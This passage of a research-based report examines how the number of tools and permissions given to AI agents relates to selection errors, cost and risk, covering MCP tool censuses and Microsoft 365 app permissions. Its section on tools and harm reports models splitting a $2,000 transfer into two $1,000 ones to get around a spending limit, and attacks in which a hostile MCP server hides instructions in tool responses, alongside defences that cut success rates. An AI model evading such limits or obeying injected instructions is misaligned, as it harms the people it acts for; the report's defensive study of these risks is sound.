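Models generally do worse as the number of tools grows. Microsoft cites a study in which large tool sets lowered some models' performance by up to 85 percent. OpenAI advises developers to offer a model fewer than 20 functions at once, although it calls this a soft suggestion and accepts up to 128.

Tools with similar names add to the problem. Microsoft's researchers found 775 tools whose names clashed with others, and 32 servers had a tool called `search`. Other names differ but are easy to confuse, such as `websearch`, `web_search` and `search_web`.

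Microsoft uses the term "tool-space interference" for cases where tools that work well separately make an agent less effective together. In its example, a system with a browser and a command line gains GitHub's MCP server. The system then has to choose among three ways to do every GitHub task. It can also lose track of its work, because switching code branches in the browser doesn't switch the branch on the command line.

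An assessor who wants to predict tool-selection errors should include redundant tools in the count. A second route to GitHub may add nothing to the agent's breadth, but it gives the model another chance to pick the wrong tool. Redundant tools are better left out when the count is used to judge breadth.

Merging tools doesn't necessarily prevent errors, because the merged tool often needs more complicated arguments. Microsoft cites a Composio test in which simplifying the structure of the arguments improved tool calling by 47 percent.

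### How many tools to show

*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that search a large collection of tools and show the model only a shortlist. A longer shortlist is more likely to contain the correct tool, but some of that improvement comes from chance, because a list of every tool would contain the correct one however bad the search was.

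Their measure, Bits-over-Random, corrects for this:

BoR = log₂(P_obs / P_rand)

P_obs is the share of requests for which the shortlist contains the correct tool, and P_rand is the share expected from a random shortlist of the same length. If one of N tools is correct and the shortlist has K tools, P_rand is K/N. Each extra bit means the search does twice as well relative to chance.

In one test, the researchers pooled 370 functions and ranked them for each request by matching words. The table shows how often the correct function made the shortlist. The last two columns are calculated from the formula.

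| Tools shown | Correct tool included | Expected by chance | BoR, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 0.3% | 7.9 |
| 5 | 84.2% | 1.4% | 6.0 |
| 20 | 87.5% | 5.4% | 4.0 |
| 50 | 90.8% | 13.5% | 2.7 |

Lengthening the shortlist from five tools to 50 includes the correct tool in only another 6.6 percent of requests, and the score falls by more than half. But a shortlist of one tool scores highest, even though it omits the correct tool more than a third of the time. The score measures how selective a shortlist is, so it can't determine the best length by itself.

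Repantis and colleagues also trained a small program to choose how many tools to show for each request, using the measure as its reward. It showed an average of 7.4 tools and included the correct one 90.3 percent of the time, almost as often as the fixed list of 50.

They then tested whether shorter tool lists helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose correctly. For this test they retrained the program with different settings, and it showed fewer tools.

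| Shortlist | Average length | Correct tool included | Claude chose it when included | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one tool | 1.0 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Length set by the program | 2.2 | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always five tools | 5.0 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Claude chose wrongly more often from five tools than from the program's lists of about two, but the six-point gap probably overstates the effect of length. The five-tool lists included the correct tool for all 23 requests of medium difficulty, and Claude got 60.9 percent of these right. The program's lists left out the correct tool for more than a third of the same requests, and those may have been the hardest ones. Overall, Claude made 88 correct choices out of 120 with the five-tool lists and 86 with the program's lists, so leaving the right tool off a short list can cause as many errors as adding wrong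 ones.

### A model that did better with more tools

Lei and colleagues ran the *MCPVerse* tasks with different numbers of tools. In the easiest setting, the model had only the servers that one known solution required. In the next, every task came with the same 218 tools. The table shows the scores of the six models that received their tools in the normal way in both settings.

| Model | Only the required servers | 218 tools | Change |
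|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 57.8 | 61.0 | +3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.8 | 50.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 48.3 | 47.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.9 | 42.3 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 33.3 | 22.8 | −10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.6 | 37.6 | −12.0 |

Claude-4-Sonnet's score rose, and one of its tasks shows how extra tools can help. With only the required servers, it gave a tool the wrong type of value for a login setting, got an error and gave up. With 218 tools, it made the same mistake but then solved the task with `fetch`, one of the extra tools.

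The gain is about eight tasks out of 250, so it could be chance. With all 552 tools, the score returned to 57.8. The result is better evidence that a strong model can cope with a long tool list than that a long list helps it. All of these models date from 2025, and Microsoft expects each new generation to handle large tool sets better.

Two other models, GPT-4o and Kimi-K2, lost 24.5 and 39.5 points, but the number of tools may not be the reason. Their interfaces accept at most 128 tools, so Lei and colleagues pasted the tool descriptions into the prompt instead. The same workaround cut Claude-4-Sonnet's score from 57.8 to 18.3 even when the model had only the required servers.

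### Searching for tools on demand

When agents look up tools as they need them, the size of the tool collection has much less effect on how many tokens they use. *DADL* (2026) describes a system that offers about 1,500 tools through two tools, `search` and `execute`, as Cloudflare's API server does with its endpoints. At 200 to 800 tokens each, the full descriptions would take up 300,000 to 1.2 million tokens, but the system gives the model only those two tools and a short introduction.

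OpenDev, the coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), has a `search_tools` tool that can return names alone, names with short descriptions, or full definitions. OpenDev adds a tool's definition to the model's input only if the agent finds that tool, so the number of input tokens spent on definitions depends on what the task needs.

A product that advertises delayed loading may not reduce the text the model reads. Barbaste and colleagues found that the `defer_mcp` setting in Mistral Vibe, another coding agent, only postpones connecting to the servers. Once Mistral Vibe connects, the model sees every tool on those servers.

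Searching also introduces a new kind of error, because it may miss the right tool. In a collection of 199 tools, Repantis and colleagues found that matching by words ranked the correct tool first for 33 percent of requests, and matching by meaning did so for 60 percent. One request about time dilation needed a tool named `reflect_notes`, which word matching was unlikely to find. A large collection can therefore lead to mistakes even if the model never sees most of it.

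### A census of 177,436 tools

*How are AI agents used?*, by Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute, reports the largest published count of agent tools, covering public MCP tools from November 2024 to February 2026. Stein searched the code-hosting site GitHub and the MCP registry Smithery and found 73,338 possible servers. After removing duplicates and projects that no GitHub user had starred, he used a language model to check that each remaining entry was a real server with clearly described tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, or about nine per server. Stein took the tool lists from the servers' descriptions without running the servers, so the lists may differ from what `tools/list` would return.

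The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also labelled the tools as perception, reasoning or action tools. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent or operate other software, for instance by editing files or controlling a browser. A separate label marks tools as general-purpose or narrow-purpose.

| Label | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
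|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| Narrow-purpose | 85.7% | 54.6% |
| General-purpose | 14.3% | 45.4% |

Action tools account for nearly two thirds of tool downloads, and general-purpose tools for nearly half. Action tools' share of monthly downloads rose from 27 to 65 percent over the 16 months. Counting published tools without weighting them by downloads would instead suggest that agents mostly read data through narrow tools.

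The census also suggests that broader servers tend to have fewer tools. About 21 percent of servers are general-purpose, but they hold only 14.3 percent of the tools. That averages roughly six tools per general-purpose server and ten per narrow one, so ranking servers by tool count would tend to put the broader ones lower.

These shares are more reliable for some labels than for others. Human raters with postgraduate degrees in machine learning agreed with 81 percent of the model's perception, reasoning and action labels, with a kappa of 0.7. They disagreed with 28 percent of its general-purpose and narrow-purpose labels. Only 21 percent of servers are labeled general-purpose, so that share could be well off. The gap between 14.3 and 45.4 percent is wide enough that some of it would probably remain with better labels, but a few very popular servers could change the download figure a lot.

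The number of published tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, which Stein treats as evidence that agents' action space is increasing rapidly. But many of these tools overlap, as Microsoft's 32 tools called `search` do, and no single agent has all of them, so the total doesn't measure how many different things any one agent can do.

### Why downloads are not calls

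A download shows that someone installed a server, but not whether an agent ever used it. Stein assumes that each installation is one use of every tool on the server. If a server has one perception tool that reads and nine action tools that write, installing it adds one perception use and nine action uses, even if the agent only reads. The assumption also gives more weight to servers that divide their functions into many tools.

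Automated testing can also make downloads overstate use. If a company's test system builds a new machine 100 times a day and installs the same server each time, it could add 100 downloads a day. But the figures leave out servers that run remotely, copies that a company stores privately and installations from a saved file. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download records, and he warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

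A model may not call a tool even when the agent has it available. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six models on tasks with tools. With neutral instructions, Claude made no tool call in 74 percent of interactions, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek. An assessor needs logs of agents' calls to find out what they do.

### Permission counts in Microsoft 365

Longer permission lists might still be a warning sign, since an app that asks for more than it needs may be careless or dishonest. The best recent data comes from *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026), which studied third-party apps that connect to Microsoft 365.

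The researchers found 8,232 apps in Microsoft's marketplace, which doesn't publish each app's full list of permissions. So they wrote a program to install the apps in a test organisation and then read their permissions. This worked for 432 apps. After adding apps from two other Microsoft stores and their own university, they had 1,069 with both a usable description and a permission list. Each app requested between one and 32 of more than 300 different permissions.

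A high count isn't necessarily suspicious, because some jobs need more access than others. About 20 percent of AI meeting assistants request more than ten permissions, while almost 40 percent of AI translation apps request just one. Longo and colleagues therefore compared each app with others that do similar work:

1. They sorted the apps into 24 topics, such as file management and e-learning, using the descriptions.
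2. Within each topic, they ran three programs that look for unusual combinations of permissions.
3. They flagged an app only if all three programs found it unusual.

This flagged 139 apps, or 13 percent. Running the programs on all the apps together, without topics, flagged far fewer, mainly those with extreme numbers of permissions.

To show which permissions made an app unusual, they gave each one a surprise score. For a permission that the app requests, the score is

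S = log(1/p) / log N

where N is the number of apps in the topic and p is the share of them that request the permission. In a topic with 64 apps, a permission that only one app requests scores 1, one that eight apps request scores 0.5, and one that 32 apps request scores 0.17.

Longo and colleagues then gave GPT-5.2 the descriptions and permissions of the most and least unusual apps, and asked it to judge whether the permissions fitted the app and whether they were risky. It labelled most of the unusual apps risky and most of the ordinary ones safe. The researchers themselves also examined eight of the flagged apps.

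| App | Purpose | Permissions | Example of what they allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| monday.com | Project management | 14 | Change any user's sign-in methods |
| Officely | Desk booking | 14 | Delete any chat message in the organisation |
| Vacation Tracker | Staff leave | 13 | Change every user's calendar |
| Seismic for Outlook | Sales | 10 | Read the organisation's whole directory |
| Podio | Custom workflows | 9 | Read and change files |
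| Brochesia | Technical support | 8 | Create channels in teams that install it |
| TeamOrgChart | Organisation charts | 5 | Read the profile of the signed-in user |
| Vizerto | AI assistant | 4 | Send messages in chats that install it |

They write that the unusual permissions look excessive in six of the eight apps, though their descriptions clearly support this for only the first four. Those four also have the most permissions, so in this small sample the count matches their judgement well. However, they chose the eight from apps they had already flagged, and an app whose only permission was Officely's permission to delete messages would have a count of one.

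The method also produces false positives and false negatives. It flagged Brochesia and Vizerto because they use permissions limited to one team or chat, which are safer but rare. It missed two notification apps that can read Teams conversations, because many other notification apps can too. The study is useful for deciding which apps to check first, but it measures how risky their permissions look, not whether the apps caused harm.

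### The Android precedent

Android apps also have to request permissions, and researchers have studied these requests for much longer. In 2014, Gorla and colleagues presented CHABADA, which groups apps by the topics of their descriptions and looks for unusual behaviour within each group. For example, sending text messages would be unusual for a weather app but not for a messaging app. Longo and colleagues, who built on this approach, write that it could flag new malware.

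A weighted score can rank apps differently from a raw count. Suppose two apps belong to a topic with 64 apps. One requests five permissions that half the apps in the topic also request, and the other requests two that no other app does. Adding up the surprise scores gives 5 × 0.17 ≈ 0.8 for the first app and 2 × 1 = 2 for the second, so the app with fewer permissions looks more unusual. A score based on rarity doesn't measure danger, because if most apps in a topic request too much, none of them will score highly.

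Longo and colleagues compared detection with and without topics, but they didn't test whether a weighted score identifies risky apps better than a plain permission count.

### Experiments on tools and harm

The most direct test would be to vary the number of an agent's tools while keeping its powers the same, and measure how much harm it does. No published experiment seems to have done this, but several come close.

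Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested the same models with and without two tools, one for transferring money and one for writing files. The rules banned transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. With tools, Llama 3.1 broke the rules or tried to in 63 percent of ordinary requests and 85 percent of requests that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. The rates for Mistral 7B were 0 and 76 percent. In one case, one of these models refused to transfer $2,000 when it could only reply in text, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had the tool.

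A model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer, so some increase was inevitable. The experiment shows that a model's written refusals poorly predict what it will do with tools, but not whether ten tools are more dangerous than two. Both models are also old and fairly weak.

In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) varied the number of MCP servers. An attacker controlled one of them and tried to make the agent misbehave, for instance by hiding instructions in a tool's response.

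| Servers connected | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 47.8% | 58.4% | 67.1% | 78.3% |
| Attacks that spread to other servers | Not applicable | 34.2% | 51.8% | 72.4% |

This is the best evidence that a count can predict risk, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of servers from the effect of what they let an agent do. The servers in the study handle files, code, databases and messages, so an agent with more of them can usually do more kinds of things. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also well behind current ones.

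A count of servers doesn't capture the rules for passing data between them, which Maloyan and Namiot also found strongly affect how often attacks succeed. When data could pass freely between servers, 61.3 percent of cross-server attacks succeeded. The rate fell to 31.7 percent when a user had to approve each transfer, and to 8.7 percent when the system blocked all transfers. Blocking transfers also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 94.2 to 61.8 percent.

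Iyer and Babu designed a test in which a system removes risky tools that the current task doesn't need. A hidden instruction then tells the agent to use one of them. If the system has removed that tool, the agent can't use it, however persuasive the instruction is. The protection depends on which tool is removed. Removing ten harmless tools instead would lower the count further without stopping the attack.

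With the same tools, the amount of harm can also depend on the model. In *Mind the GAP*, the share of interactions without a forbidden tool call ranged from 21 to 80 percent across the six models. Among interactions with at least one tool call, that share ranged only from 11 to 24 percent. Much of the apparent difference in safety came from some models using tools less often.

Yang and colleagues say future work on over-privileged tool use should test larger tool sets, among other things. Microsoft's Azure server would suit such an experiment because it can offer the same operations either as 276 separate tools or as one. Researchers could give an agent the same tasks and credentials in both modes and compare how often it does something harmful. Any difference would come from how the tools are packaged.

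### When a count is fair evidence

Tool counts are fair evidence of which of two agents has more breadth when both tool lists cover the same service, the assessor counted them by the same rule, and neither contains a general-purpose tool. Most additional tools then probably add functions. The comparison is safest when one list contains every tool in the other. GitHub's MCP server had 91 tools when Microsoft surveyed it, and GitHub also offers subsets of them at separate addresses. An agent with a subset can do no more through the server than an agent with all 91, if both use the same credentials.

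If any condition fails, the agent with the higher count may be able to do less. The difference in tool count between a Zendesk server and a GitHub server mostly reflects how the two developers divided functions into tools. Two people who count the Azure server's tools by different rules can get 276 and 1. A single shell can also let an agent do more than any number of typed tools, so the assessor should look for general-purpose tools before reading the total.

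Permission counts are most useful for comparing apps that do the same job on the same platform, where an unusually long list is a good reason to check an app first. Apps with short lists still need checking, because one permission may cover the whole organisation.

The relevant count for cost and selection errors is the number of tools shown to the model at once. The table lists some claims readers might meet and what to ask about each.

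| Claim | What to ask |
|---|---|
| "It has 12 tools, so it's cheaper to run than one with 60." | Does each agent load all its tools, and how many tokens do they take up? |
| "It has 1,500 tools, so the model will get confused." | How many does the model see at once, and how good is the search? |
| "It has one tool, so it's easy to control." | Is the tool general-purpose, and which credentials can it use? |
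| "People have downloaded it a million times, so agents rely on it." | Are there logs of actual calls? |
| "It needs only two permissions, so it's low risk." | Which operations and whose data do they cover? |

A count is also useful for tracking one agent over time, as long as the counting rule stays the same. If an agent had 31 tools last month and has 34 now, someone should find out what the three new ones do. An unchanged total is weaker evidence, because a developer may have swapped one tool for another or added a write option to an existing one. Only 226 of the 1,470 servers that Microsoft surveyed declare that their tool lists can change while running, but an update can change any server's list. Comparing saved tool names, descriptions and arguments with the current ones takes little more effort than comparing totals and also catches these changes.
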